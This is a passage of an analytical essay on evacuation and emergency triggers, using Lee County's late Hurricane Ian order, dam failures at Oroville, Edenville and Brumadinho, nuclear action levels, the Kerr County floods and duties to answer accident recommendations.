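A county in the path of a hurricane has a day or two to decide whether to evacuate its coast, so emergency managers try to agree beforehand on trigger points for ordering an evacuation. This approach suits hurricanes better than most dangers because forecasters publish new figures every few hours and planners know roughly how long an evacuation takes. Lee County, on Florida's southwest coast, had a written trigger when Hurricane Ian approached in September 2022. The forecast met it on a Sunday night, but the county did not order anyone to leave until Tuesday morning.

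### Counting back from the wind

The main reason to evacuate is storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes onto land. Planners use a computer model called SLOSH to map how far the water could reach in storms of different strengths. According to the Southwest Florida Regional Planning Council's *Storm Tide Atlas* (2010), the region bases its evacuation zones and its studies of population, shelters and traffic on these maps. Lee County's zones run from A, the lowest-lying and most exposed, to E.

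The studies also estimate clearance time, the hours needed to move everyone out of a zone once the order is given. It depends on how many people leave, how quickly they set off and how far they go. A zone can have several clearance times, which may differ by a day or more.

The deadline for completing an evacuation is the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds (39 miles per hour or more), which make bridges and open roads dangerous. These winds can arrive many hours before landfall, when the storm's centre crosses the coast. In *Evacuation Decision Assistance Tool for Government Officials*, an older guide, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises officials to work out when to start an evacuation by subtracting the clearance time from the arrival time of these winds, and to allow for other factors such as the time of day.

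Emergency managers can do this with HURREVAC, a free web-based program that combines live wind and surge forecasts with local clearance times (FEMA, *HURREVAC*, 2024). The program shows when an evacuation decision is due, but officials still have to make it.

Suppose forecasters expect tropical-storm-force winds in 60 hours. Clearing the zone takes 30 hours, and the county first needs 6 hours to open shelters, post police at junctions and tell the public.

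60 − 30 − 6 = 24

The county must decide within 24 hours. If that deadline falls at two in the morning, the county should decide the previous afternoon, because many people will sleep through an order given at night.

### Why some evacuations will be needless

In this example, the county has to decide 36 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrive. Ian's centre came ashore 16 hours after the first winds of that strength. With the same gap, the county would have to decide 52 hours before landfall.

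Forecasts at that range are good but not precise. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023), the National Hurricane Center's official account of the storm, gives the agency's average track errors for the previous five years as 61 nautical miles at 48 hours and 78 at 60 hours. That suggests an average error of about 67 nautical miles (77 miles) at 52 hours.

Surge can vary greatly over a much shorter distance. During Ian, the water rose nearly 13 feet above the normal high-tide line at Fort Myers Beach, but only 4.5 feet at a sensor less than 30 miles away. In Tampa Bay, where the wind blew offshore, the water fell below its usual level. Officials around Tampa had ordered evacuations on the Monday. They were still right to do so, because a small northward shift in the track could have caused extreme flooding in places that stayed dry.

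A county can reduce such errors by waiting, but only if it has time to spare. If the county in the example waited 12 hours past its deadline, the average track error would fall to about 52 nautical miles, but the county would have 24 hours left for an evacuation that takes 36 hours.

In 2008, Eva Regnier used the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes to estimate how many evacuations would be false alarms. She found that, with typical clearance times, at least 76% would be if officials wanted no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes.

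### Lee County's written trigger

Until 2010, Lee County had a "Just In-Case" policy of planning for a hurricane one category stronger than the forecast, knowing it would probably evacuate too many people. New surge maps then showed something close to the worst case, which enlarged the evacuation zones and lengthened clearance times. After consulting 33 agencies, organisations and municipalities, the county adopted a "Just In-Time" policy based more closely on the forecast for each storm.

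Lee County (2018) set out the resulting rule in the emergency plan that was in force for Ian. It is a chart with the height of the water along the top and its probability down the side. Each cell names the zones to evacuate. An evacuation of Zone A is indicated at any of these levels:

- a 10% chance of six feet of water
- a 20% chance of five feet
- a 40% chance of four feet
- a 60% chance of three feet

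News reports gave two different thresholds, both correct, because they cited different cells of the same chart. An NPR report carried by GBH gave a 10% chance of six feet, while *The Hurricane Investigation*, by the local television station Fox 4, gave a 40% chance of four feet.

The chart amounts to a cost-loss rule. The county set the threshold for six feet of water at 10%, so it accepted up to nine needless evacuations of Zone A for each necessary one. It required a higher probability before evacuating people for shallower water.

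But the chart "does not address timing issues", according to a note beside it. The county kept its timetable in a separate document, the Time Delineated Schedule, so a reader of the chart could learn that Zone A needed to be evacuated, but not by what hour.

According to the plan, clearance times might force staff to rely at first on general maps of possible surge, because good surge forecasts could come too late, and a severe storm might require decisions "with little solid information".

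### From the forecast to the order

Ian formed in the Caribbean on Friday 23 September, and Lee County was already inside the forecast cone, the area that probably contains the path of the storm's centre. On Sunday forecasters briefed county leaders on a worst case of 10 to 15 feet of surge between Fort Myers and Tampa Bay, according to Fox 4's *The Evacuation Investigation*. The table begins that night and draws on the official storm report, Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023), Fox 4's investigation and the Miami Herald's *72 hours before landfall*.

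| Local time | Hours before tropical-storm-force winds | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Sun 25 Sept, 11 p.m. | 48 | Forecasters issue a surge watch for the county and predict 4 to 7 feet. They put the chance of at least four feet at 50–69%, and of at least six feet at 40–49%. |
| Mon 26 Sept, 10:42 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 36 to 32 | Hillsborough, Sarasota, Manatee and Charlotte counties announce evacuations. |
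| Mon, 3 p.m. | 32 | Lee's county manager, Roger Desjarlais, says there is no decision yet, but that nervous island residents may leave. |
| Mon, 5 p.m. | 30 | Forecasters raise the surge watch to a warning. |
| Mon, 7:03 p.m. | 28 | A county press officer emails colleagues a draft evacuation order. |
| Tue 27 Sept, 7 a.m. | 16 | Lee orders the evacuation of Zone A and parts of Zone B. |
| Tue, 8:45 a.m. | 14 | The order expands to all of Zone B. |
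| Tue, 1:45 p.m. | 9 | The order expands to parts of Zone C. |
| Tue, 6:30 p.m. | 4½ | The county texts residents to be in shelter by 8 p.m. |
| Tue, 11 p.m. | 0 | Tropical-storm-force winds arrive. |
| Wed 28 Sept, 3:05 p.m. | — | Ian makes landfall on Cayo Costa, an island in Lee County. |

The forecast on Sunday night met the trigger for Zone A on two measures. The chance of six feet of water was at least four times its threshold, and the chance of four feet was also above its threshold. The county gave its first evacuation order 32 hours later.

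Its northern neighbour, Charlotte County, ordered about 40,000 people to evacuate on Monday afternoon, but Collier County, to the south, waited until 3:45 p.m. on Tuesday to make its evacuation mandatory.

Ian's surge reached 10 to 15 feet above ground at Fort Myers Beach. Bucci and colleagues attribute 41 U.S. deaths to the surge, 36 of them in Lee County. The storm's national death toll was at least 156, including 90 indirect deaths from causes such as accidents, heart attacks and delayed medical care. Some press reports gave higher figures for Lee County, such as 57, because they counted all deaths related to the storm.

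### Whether the order was late

County officials stressed that the first order came 32 hours before landfall, but people who had to cross a bridge had only 16 hours before the winds arrived. Published clearance times vary, so the table below counts back from 11 p.m. on Tuesday using several of them. The clearance times come from GBH, the Miami Herald's *SW Florida residents in Ian's path had about a day's warning* and *Did Lee County's "Just-in-Time" evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?*, an investigation by the public radio station WGCU. The table does not include time for mobilising.

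| Clearance time | Who has to move | Latest time for the order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | Zones A, B and C, to shelters inside the county | Tuesday, 3 a.m. |
| 36 hours | Zone A | Monday, 11 a.m. |
| 41 hours | Upper estimate for evacuating within the county | Monday, 6 a.m. |
| 48 hours | Everyone in the county, according to the state's emergency chief | Sunday, 11 p.m. |
| 89 hours | Upper estimate for leaving the region | Saturday, 6 a.m. |

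The county was late by all these figures, but a Tampa Bay Times analysis published by the Miami Herald found that the mandatory orders left enough time under the county's shorter estimates of evacuation time. The orders came hours too late under its worst-case estimates, which assume that everyone in a zone leaves at once.

Residents did not all leave at once. The county's after-action report describes few traffic problems and plenty of room in shelters, which had space for more than 34,000 people and held about 6,000 on the day of landfall. Congestion therefore does not explain why most of those who stayed did so. These residents may have needed more time to take the danger seriously, find somewhere to go and pack, or they may have intended to stay whatever the county ordered.

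Officials' mixed messages probably did not help. At the Tuesday news conference, Desjarlais called the order "as mandatory as can be", but he also told people to take their time and said staying home might not be a bad option, depending on where they lived. Kathrine Morong, a Zone A resident who had been ready for days, told the Miami Herald that by the time she left, it was already storming and she could not find a room nearby. An earlier order would probably have saved some lives, but nobody can say how many of the 36 people would have obeyed it.

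### The officials' defence

County leaders said that Ian's track was too uncertain. It was hard to forecast because the storm moved roughly parallel to the coast, so a slight turn could shift its landfall a long way. The official three-day forecasts missed by an average of 111 nautical miles, compared with 91 in previous years. Late on Monday, forecasters still predicted a direct hit on Tampa Bay.

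But some of the county's claims were wrong. Cecil Pendergrass, who chaired the county commission, said that Lee was outside the cone 72 hours before the storm. According to Bucci and colleagues, every cone contained the place where Ian came ashore. Desjarlais had said on Monday that the county was in the very centre of the cone a couple of days earlier. He found this reassuring because "the storm will never, ever behave that way". Any one exact track is unlikely, but a place at the centre of the cone is still at greater risk than one at its edge.

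Uncertainty about the track was also a poor reason to set aside the surge probabilities, because forecasters calculate them from many possible tracks. A 40% chance of six feet of surge already accounts for the chance that the storm goes elsewhere. In its log, the county gave a "lack of storm surge data" as another reason for waiting, although under the plan staff were supposed to use general surge maps until better forecasts arrived.

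Surge predictions did increase drastically on the day before landfall, as the county later said, which explains why it expanded the order on Tuesday but not why it waited 32 hours to issue the first one. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, Desjarlais was still describing a surge of up to seven feet, which forecasters had already given as the top of their range on Sunday night.

Desjarlais also argued that charts and clearance studies are only "a place to start". Local officials need some discretion, because no chart can anticipate every storm. But this chart was already a sliding scale that required less certainty for deeper water, so officials who depart from it should be able to say which fact it left out.

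Kevin Ruane, a county commissioner, offered one such fact when he said that the schools, which the county needed as shelters, were open on Monday. This is a real obstacle, but the time needed to turn schools into shelters should be counted in the mobilisation time. If that takes a day, the county has to close the schools a day earlier, and it could have announced on Sunday evening that they would not open on Monday.

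State officials also worried about repeating the over-evacuation of Hurricane Irma in 2017. On the Sunday before Ian, Kevin Guthrie, head of Florida's emergency management division, said the state had "over-evacuated" nearly 2 million people during Irma. Governor Ron DeSantis added that evacuation causes traffic deaths. Daniel Noah of the National Weather Service gave a lower estimate of 1.2 million people who had not needed to leave, or 20% of about 6 million evacuees.

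Both men had a point, but the remedy for this problem is to give clearer advice to people outside the danger zones. Guthrie himself was urging Floridians to check whether they lived in one. Zone A is the area most exposed to surge, so evacuating its residents would not have repeated the main mistake made during Irma.

The after-action report nevertheless concludes that the timing of the orders "aligned" with the county's plans. Fox 4 concluded that the plan called for evacuation from 11 p.m. on Sunday. The two could disagree because the trigger had no deadline. Under a better rule, the order would go out when the chart indicates an evacuation and the time left is no more than the time needed for mobilisation and clearance, unless a named official writes down why it should not.

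### Before Milton

Two years later, Hurricane Milton crossed the Gulf towards the same coast. On Sunday 6 October 2024, Lee County (2024) announced that it expected to order evacuations as soon as Monday and no later than Tuesday morning. That evening it said it would announce the orders at noon on Monday, and told coastal residents that they did not need to wait for the announcement before leaving. The after-action report on Ian had recommended that the county tell the public about the timing of evacuation orders and the thresholds for issuing them. For Milton, the county told the public about the timing.

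On Monday Lee County ordered everyone out of Zones A and B, more than 416,000 people, and opened shelters at 3 p.m. It then told residents to be in a safe place by 10 p.m. on Tuesday. Hurricane Milton came ashore farther north, near Sarasota, on Wednesday evening, more than two days after the order.

The written plan doesn't fully explain why Lee County acted quickly before Milton in October 2024. The decision was easier because forecasters expected 6 to 10 feet of surge in the county, and their surge forecast had held steady for 24 hours, as the county's public safety director told the Cape Coral Breeze. Officials also remembered the criticism after Ian, and residents remembered the flooding. A county without a chart might well have acted as quickly.

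Smaller local governments acted before Lee County did in both Hurricane Ian and Hurricane Milton. The island city of Sanibel declared a voluntary evacuation on the Monday before Ian, while the county was still undecided. Before Milton, the manager of Fort Myers Beach ordered a mandatory evacuation a day before the county did (Mayberg 2024, *Fort Myers Beach issues evacuation order*). If more than one official can order an evacuation, one official's hesitation is less dangerous, although conflicting orders may confuse people.

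Lee County adopted a new emergency plan in December 2024 (Lee County, 2024). Its opening page describes the plan as "general guidelines" that emergency staff can modify, and says it creates no right or duty enforceable in court. Other public guidance is vaguer than the old chart. For example, *Know Your Evacuation Zone*, from the Village of Estero in Lee County, tells residents to expect a mandatory order when there is a "high probability" of life-threatening surge. It gives no number, so residents cannot tell from it whether officials have missed their own trigger.

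Researchers do not appear to have tested whether written triggers make counties order evacuations sooner. A study could compare counties with and without such triggers, measuring the time between a surge forecast that reaches a set threshold and the evacuation order. It would have to account for differences in roads and population, and for the fact that better-run counties probably write better plans. Until then, the case for written triggers rests on reasoning and on episodes such as Hurricane Ian, in which officials had a written trigger and did not follow it.

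### What false alarms cost

In a needless evacuation, people lose wages and pay for fuel and hotels, and businesses lose sales. The economist John Whitehead estimated in 2003 that evacuating the North Carolina coast would cost households about $1 million to $50 million, depending on the storm and how officials handled it. Officials should weigh these costs against the deaths and injuries that evacuation prevents.

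Evacuations can also kill people. When Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, more than 2 million people left the Houston area, many of them from places not under evacuation orders. They spent many hours in traffic and extreme heat, and a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire, killing 23. Roughly a hundred people died in connection with the evacuation, far more than the wind and water killed in Texas. The storm then turned and struck near the Louisiana border. A county that sets its thresholds too low may therefore cause deaths, especially if it moves frail people or prompts people outside the evacuation zones to leave.

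Officials often also fear that a false alarm will lead people to ignore the next warning. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after evacuation orders for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996. They found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the next storm.

Research on tornadoes is less reassuring about false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across areas of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher. This finding may not apply to hurricanes, because evacuation orders are rare and people who evacuated needlessly can usually see on television that the storm hit somewhere else. Tornado warnings come only minutes ahead, and a household may hear several in a year.

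About 35,000 people used Lee County's shelters during Irma and about 6,000 during Ian. Irma's false alarms might explain some of this drop, but so might the late evacuation order for Ian and days of news coverage focused on Tampa. The false alarms most clearly affected officials, who were warning about over-evacuation three days before Ian struck.

### What better forecasts change

Forecasts are improving quickly, partly because of AI models that learn from past weather instead of solving equations for the atmosphere. Google DeepMind reported in June 2025 that its model predicted a storm's position five days ahead about as accurately as the leading conventional system did three and a half days ahead. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center began using it that season.

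Better forecasts give officials more accurate information when they decide whether to evacuate, but they don't shorten the evacuation. If a zone takes 30 hours to clear and the county needs 6 to mobilise, officials still have to decide 36 hours before the winds arrive. Suppose AI models make forecasts as accurate as older ones were a day closer to landfall. The county in the earlier example, deciding 52 hours ahead, would then face an average track error of about 40 nautical miles instead of 67. It could order fewer needless evacuations without deciding any later.

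Some needless evacuations would remain, because 40 nautical miles is still more than the distance between Ian's worst surge and the sensor that recorded 4.5 feet. Ian also strengthened rapidly after passing Cuba, which forecasters found harder to predict than its track.

Officials may see better forecasts as a reason to wait, as Lee County did with its Just In-Time policy. Waiting is safe only if they still allow the full clearance time, which is probably getting longer. The county put its population at about 714,000 in its 2018 plan and more than 880,000 in its 2024 plan, and people on its barrier islands still have to leave by bridge or boat.

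## Setting triggers for dams, nuclear plants and floods

Lee County's hurricane trigger was discretionary and had no deadline. Dam owners and nuclear operators work under stricter plans, which list the conditions that count as an emergency and the people to call. Nuclear operators must also make those calls within a fixed number of minutes. Even so, in 2020 a Michigan county moved people out of the path of a dam failure mainly because its emergency manager acted before the dam's plan required it.

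### How a dam emergency plan works

The *Federal Guidelines for Emergency Action Planning for Dams*, which FEMA published in 2013, divide the work between the dam's owner and local government.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Dam operator | Notices something unusual, by eye or by instrument, and confirms it |
| Classification | Dam owner | Assigns an emergency level |
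| Notification | Dam owner, then local emergency managers | Call a fixed list of people in a fixed order |
| Evacuation | Local or state officials with the legal power | Warn people in the mapped flood zone and move them out |
| All-clear | Owner for the dam, government for the public | Declare the emergency over |

The guidelines recommend four levels. "High flow" means the river is flooding but the dam is sound, and "non-failure" covers a fault that will not by itself destroy the dam. "Potential failure" means the dam may fail but there is still time to act, and "imminent failure" means it has failed, is failing or is about to fail. A sample table links these levels to things an operator can see. New seepage is classed as non-failure, but it becomes a potential failure if the water turns cloudy or the flow increases, and an imminent failure if the flow exceeds a set number of gallons per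 minute.

The owner's staff then call the local emergency authorities, the state dam safety office and the owners of neighbouring dams. Local authorities call the police, the fire service, residents and the National Weather Service. Each person should have to make no more than three or four calls, and prewritten messages help callers avoid jargon. If failure is imminent, the operator on site may need permission to call without consulting a superior. Flood maps show how far the water would reach and when it would arrive.

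The people who understand the dam therefore cannot order an evacuation themselves, and a good deal depends on their telephone call to officials who have that authority but may not understand the dam.

### Oroville, 2017

On 7 February 2017 a hole opened in the main spillway of Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States. Managers activated an emergency plan that day, but for nearly a week they told the public there was no immediate danger, according to the Associated Press (2017).

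Releasing more water down Oroville's broken main spillway would damage it further, but releasing less would let the lake rise and pour over the emergency spillway, a concrete weir above a bare hillside, which had never been used. Managers also worried that debris in the river would flood the power station. The Independent Forensic Team's *Oroville Dam Spillway Incident* (2018) found that they limited the main spillway's flow against the advice of engineers and geologists, who had recognised that the rock below the weir was poor. Water crossed the weir on the morning of 11 February. The acting head of the state water department told a briefing that day that the hillside was "solid rock", the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported.

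The next afternoon a geologist showed the department's local chief a photograph of severe erosion below the weir. According to KQED's *Oroville Crisis*, Sheriff Kory Honea, who could order an evacuation, was about to go home when he heard someone ask whether he knew about the picture. He had to ask what it meant. Officials left to discuss it for 10 or 15 minutes and came back worried.

Honea asked how close the erosion was to the weir. According to the Chico News & Review's *Out of the frying pan …*, it was about 30 feet away and advancing 30 feet an hour, which left an hour to evacuate the city of Oroville. He proposed an evacuation and asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody did. The incident log records an evacuation order for about 188,000 people at 3:44 p.m.

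Operators had begun releasing more water down the main spillway nine minutes earlier, and the overflow stopped at about 8 p.m. The weir held, and two days later officials replaced the evacuation order with a warning that residents should be ready to leave again. Honea was still right to order the evacuation, because he had only an hour's margin.

The notification nearly failed. Honea was in the command post but learned of the danger by overhearing a conversation. A 2014 safety review had considered this kind of erosion too unlikely to study seriously. The federal sample table classifies an active gully in an earth spillway as a potential failure, and a gully advancing on the control structure as an imminent failure. A rule like that would have required someone to tell the sheriff when the hillside began to wash away.

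Sorensen and Mileti (2018) found in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* that a lack of flood maps, plans, prewritten messages and drills also delayed the public warnings. California has since set new requirements for dam emergency plans and created a division to oversee dam safety planning, according to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office.

### Edenville, 2020

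The written plan for Edenville Dam in Michigan had definite triggers, but they contradicted one another. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022) compared its passages in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams*. "Condition B" meant that failure was likely but not certain, and the plan advised against starting an evacuation then. "Condition A" meant that the dam had failed or was obviously about to. But according to another passage, operators should declare Condition A as soon as a problem was getting worse.

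After heavy rain in May 2020, the lake behind the dam rose to a record level. The table combines times from France and colleagues, FEMA's *Michigan Dam Incident Response Review* (2022), and Midland County Central Dispatch's alert *Dams in Midland appear structurally sound at this time* (2020).

| Time | Hours before failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 18 May, about 9 p.m. | 20½ | Operators tell Midland County's emergency manager that they are unsure how the dam will fare overnight. |
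| About midnight | 17½ | The county orders an evacuation. |
| Tue 19 May, 12:30 a.m. | 17 | Operators activate the emergency plan. |
| 2:21 a.m. | 15 | The county reports that the dams appear sound, but still recommends evacuation because of flooding. |
| 3:30 a.m. | 14 | The operator declares Condition B. |
| 4:35 a.m. | 13 | The county receives notice of Condition B. |
| About 9 a.m. | 8½ | Operators notify the state's dam safety officials. |
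| 5:35 p.m. | 0 | The dam fails. |

The embankment gave way in seconds because loose, wet sand inside it suddenly lost its strength. The water was still at least a foot below the top, and nobody had predicted this kind of failure. On one reading of the plan, the evacuation would not have started until 5:35 p.m. Flooding from the breach destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. About 11,000 people had to leave their homes. Most of the first group had left many hours beforehand, and no deaths or serious injuries were reported.

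The emergency manager had practical reasons to act early. Floodwater could reach the nearest communities within one to five hours of a breach, and late in the evening people were at home and near their phones. The county also relied on volunteer firefighters, and at least eight times as many were available outside working hours. In an exercise the previous year, local officials had realised they would need to decide sooner than the plan indicated.

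France and colleagues think that officials would probably have ordered an evacuation by late morning anyway, which would have left enough time. They also note that no engineer advised the emergency manager, and that such advice might even have delayed her. Her decision was good partly because she treated the operators' uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas Lee County's leaders waited because they were unsure of Hurricane Ian's track.

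### Brumadinho, 2019

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam and was responsible for the sirens in the area just below it. The sirens did not sound, which Vale blamed on the speed of the collapse.

The cause was the same sudden loss of strength as at Edenville. But Vale's offices and canteen stood directly below the dam, which failed at lunchtime. Even a siren that sounded as soon as the dam began to move would have given many of the victims only a minute or so. An expert panel commissioned by Vale's lawyers found that the instruments had detected no significant movement beforehand, so a trigger based on movement would have failed too.

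A trigger based on the dam's calculated margin of safety might have worked. In 2018 the inspection company TÜV SÜD estimated that the dam's strength was only 1.09 times the load on it, below a common standard of 1.3, but still certified the dam as stable. Vale could have moved the canteen months earlier without knowing when, or whether, the dam would fail.

Two weeks after the disaster, Vale sounded sirens and evacuated about 500 people living below another of its dams, at Barão de Cocais, after an auditor declined to certify the dam's stability. The dam did not collapse, and years later many residents still could not go home. A trigger based on a long-term weakness can keep people out of their homes for as long as it lasts, so it works better for moving a canteen or repairing a dam than for evacuating a village.

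| | Oroville | Edenville | Brumadinho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation order | About an hour before the feared collapse | 17½ hours before the collapse | None |
| Result | 188,000 people ordered out; the weir held | 11,000 evacuated; no deaths | 270 deaths |
| Trigger | None for this kind of erosion | Contradictory and probably too late | None that came before the collapse |
| Notification | Reached the sheriff by chance | Informal calls came before the formal notice | Sirens silent |
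| Authority | Sheriff acted within the hour | County acted ahead of the plan | Vale controlled both the dam and the alarm |

Notification was the weak point at Oroville. At Edenville, an official who was willing to use her authority made up for a poor trigger. Brumadinho needed an earlier trigger, because by the time there was anything to report, it was too late for many people to escape.

### Nuclear emergency action levels

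American nuclear plants have the strictest triggers. During the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators took more than three hours to declare a general emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required every plant to have emergency action levels, which are preset conditions, many of them instrument readings, that put an event into one of four classes:

- **Unusual event:** a possible reduction in the plant's safety.
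- **Alert:** an actual or possible substantial reduction in safety.
- **Site area emergency:** actual or likely major failures of equipment that protects the public.
- **General emergency:** actual or imminent serious damage to the reactor core, with a possible loss of containment.

Many of the levels concern three barriers that hold in radioactive material: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. Under the industry's standard scheme, a plant declares an alert if either of the first two is lost or threatened, and a site area emergency if any two of the three are. It declares a general emergency if two are lost and the third is at least threatened. Operators use temperature, pressure and radiation readings to determine which barriers have been lost.

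Under a rule the NRC adopted in 2011, operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the evidence is available in the control room. They may not use that time to try to fix the problem and so avoid a declaration. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. At Edenville, the county received notice of Condition B 65 minutes after the operator declared it.

The rule is only partly automatic, because it requires a declaration and some telephone calls but not an evacuation. In a general emergency, the plant must recommend how to protect the public, and state or local officials decide whether to follow that advice. Operators can also use their own judgement to declare an emergency when no listed condition applies.

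Several things make these deadlines workable. The country has fewer than a hundred large power reactors, all under one federal regulator. Their control rooms are staffed day and night, and instruments measure most of the relevant conditions. Plants practise with state and local authorities at least every two years, and the NRC tracks how accurately and quickly operators classify emergencies in drills.

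An operator that repeatedly fails could also lose its licence and the income from its plant. This threat works badly for dams. In 2018 the federal regulator revoked the Edenville dam's licence to generate power because its owner had failed to enlarge the spillways. The owner lost revenue it could have spent on repairs, while the dam still held back the lake. State authorities regulate more than 90% of American dams, and many of these authorities rely mainly on physical inspections.

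An unnecessary low-level declaration takes up some staff time and may produce an alarming headline, but a mistaken evacuation is much more disruptive. Two days into the Three Mile Island accident, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour directly above a vent. Federal officials thought the reading came from outside the plant, where it would have been far more dangerous, and recommended an evacuation. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and roughly 140,000 people left the area. A trigger therefore has to specify both the level that calls for action and where to measure it.

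After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, about 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after a hurried evacuation, even though the danger that prompted it was real. Their deaths are a strong reason to make the telephone call automatic but leave the decision to evacuate to someone who can consider the risks to patients.

### Releasing money before a flood

In 2020, along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, the United Nations tested a flood trigger that released money instead of moving people. The UN had agreed beforehand which forecasts would trigger action, which agencies would act and how to pay for it. A forecast of severe flooding about ten days ahead would start preparations, and a second forecast about five days ahead would start the aid.

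The river met the first condition on 4 July and the second a week later. The UN's emergency fund provided $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent roughly 23,000 households about $53 each by mobile phone. The floods were among the worst in decades.

Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill, Stefan Dercon and Ben Brunckhorst compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed on less costly terms. Because the study mainly compared cash with no cash, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

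The UN could make this trigger almost automatic because a false alarm would have wasted little. If the flood had not come, poor families would still have had 53 dollars. Under the cost-loss rule, that small loss justifies acting on a fairly low probability. The second forecast also let the agencies prepare early but wait to commit all the money until the danger was clearer.

### Kerr County, 2025

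The National Weather Service issued a flood watch for Kerr County, Texas, on the afternoon of 3 July 2025. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July it issued a flash flood warning serious enough to set off mobile phones. At 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency, its highest alert level. The Guadalupe River rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes. More than 130 people died in central Texas, most of them in Kerr County, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river.

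None of these warnings appears to have required a specific county official to take a specific action. The sheriff and the emergency coordinator were asleep when the 1:14 warning came, and the county judge, the county's chief elected official, was out of town. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked a dispatcher to send an alert through the county's telephone system. The dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve it, and some residents received nothing from that system until hours later. The county had no flood sirens. It had discussed them for years but failed to get a grant. Two days before the flood, a state inspector had confirmed that Camp Mystic had a written emergency plan.

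Downstream in Comfort, a town in the next county, volunteers had recently expanded a siren system. One siren was connected to a river gauge and could sound automatically at a set water level. The sirens sounded on 4 July, and nobody in Comfort died. But the flood reached Comfort hours later than it reached places upstream, and in daylight, so the sirens were only part of the reason.

Many Weather Service flash flood warnings are not followed by a disaster, so evacuating a whole county each time would be unreasonable. Waking an official and walking children from riverside cabins to higher ground takes much less effort. A county or camp could require those steps after every night-time flash flood warning without knowing how high the river would rise.

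Under laws Texas passed in September 2025, youth camps may no longer house children in cabins on floodplains, with limited exceptions, and they must have evacuation plans, trained staff and warning systems. The state also required sirens in flood-prone areas and set aside money for them. Keeping children out of floodplain cabins is the most reliable of these measures because it doesn't depend on a person or gauge setting off a siren in time, or on anyone waking up.

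### Choices in writing a trigger

Whoever sets a trigger has to decide which actions should be automatic. The best candidates are cheap and easy to reverse, such as calling the sheriff, waking a duty officer, opening a shelter or sending a small payment. Mass evacuations are expensive and sometimes deadly, so an official should usually make the final decision. That official still needs a deadline, because an advisory trigger without one can let them keep putting off the decision.

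A trigger can also use one measure or several. Suppose that each of two independent measures appears before 80% of disasters and in 10% of quiet periods. A trigger that needs only one of them will catch 96% of disasters but go off in 19% of quiet periods. Requiring both reduces false alarms to 1% of quiet periods, but the trigger will then miss 36% of disasters. Requiring only one therefore suits a telephone call, while requiring both may suit an expensive action. Neither rule helps against a danger the measures don't cover, as at Edenville, so the list should also let someone act on judgement. AI developers face similar choices when they set capability thresholds, though they have far less experience of what to measure.

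Overriding a trigger to act early should be easier than overriding it to delay. An official should be free to act early, as Midland County's emergency manager did, at least when this causes little expense or disruption. As with hurricane evacuations, an official who wants to delay should have to put the reason in writing before the deadline passes, and someone outside the office should see it. One sentence is enough, since a county facing a flood has no time for a report, but the official should also say when he or she will decide again.

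## Requiring officials to answer a warning

Most people who receive a warning are free to say nothing. No rule required Israeli naval intelligence to send its reply to the 2003 letter about Hezbollah's missiles. A duty to respond sets a deadline for an answer. American accident investigators have been backed by such a duty since 1975. The collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, showed its limits. The FAA, the aviation regulator, had answered the investigators' recommendation of a cockpit warning system by rejecting it. Its own controllers had asked it to move a helicopter route, and no law required anyone to tell them why the route was not moved.

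### Three strengths of duty

A legislature can choose how much to demand:

- **Answer by a deadline:** the recipient must reply but can refuse in private.
- **Comply or give reasons in public:** the recipient can still refuse, but outsiders can read the reasons and dispute them.
- **Comply:** the recipient must take the action. Somebody therefore needs the authority to compel it.

Regulators often have the authority to compel action. The day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded about 170 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. The accident investigators could only make recommendations. The four laws described next also do not require officials to comply with a warning, though some make refusal harder than others.

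### What four laws require

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate transport. Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration, 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must give a proposed timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. Each year the Secretary must also tell Congress which airline recommendations the department has refused or not finished carrying out, and explain any missed deadline.

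This law has two gaps. The 90-day deadline applies only to the first reply, so the argument that follows can last for years. The law also binds only the Secretary. After the Washington collision, 14 of the board's 50 recommendations went to the Army, a military aviation board and a technical standards body, which the law does not cover.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) applies more widely, to anyone who receives a recommendation from an air accident investigator. The recipient must acknowledge it and report within 90 days on action taken or under consideration, according to aviationreporting.eu's *Safety Recommendations*. A recipient that plans no action must give reasons. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether they find the reply adequate. Under the regulation, a recommendation "shall in no case create a presumption of blame or liability", which should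 help companies reply candidly.

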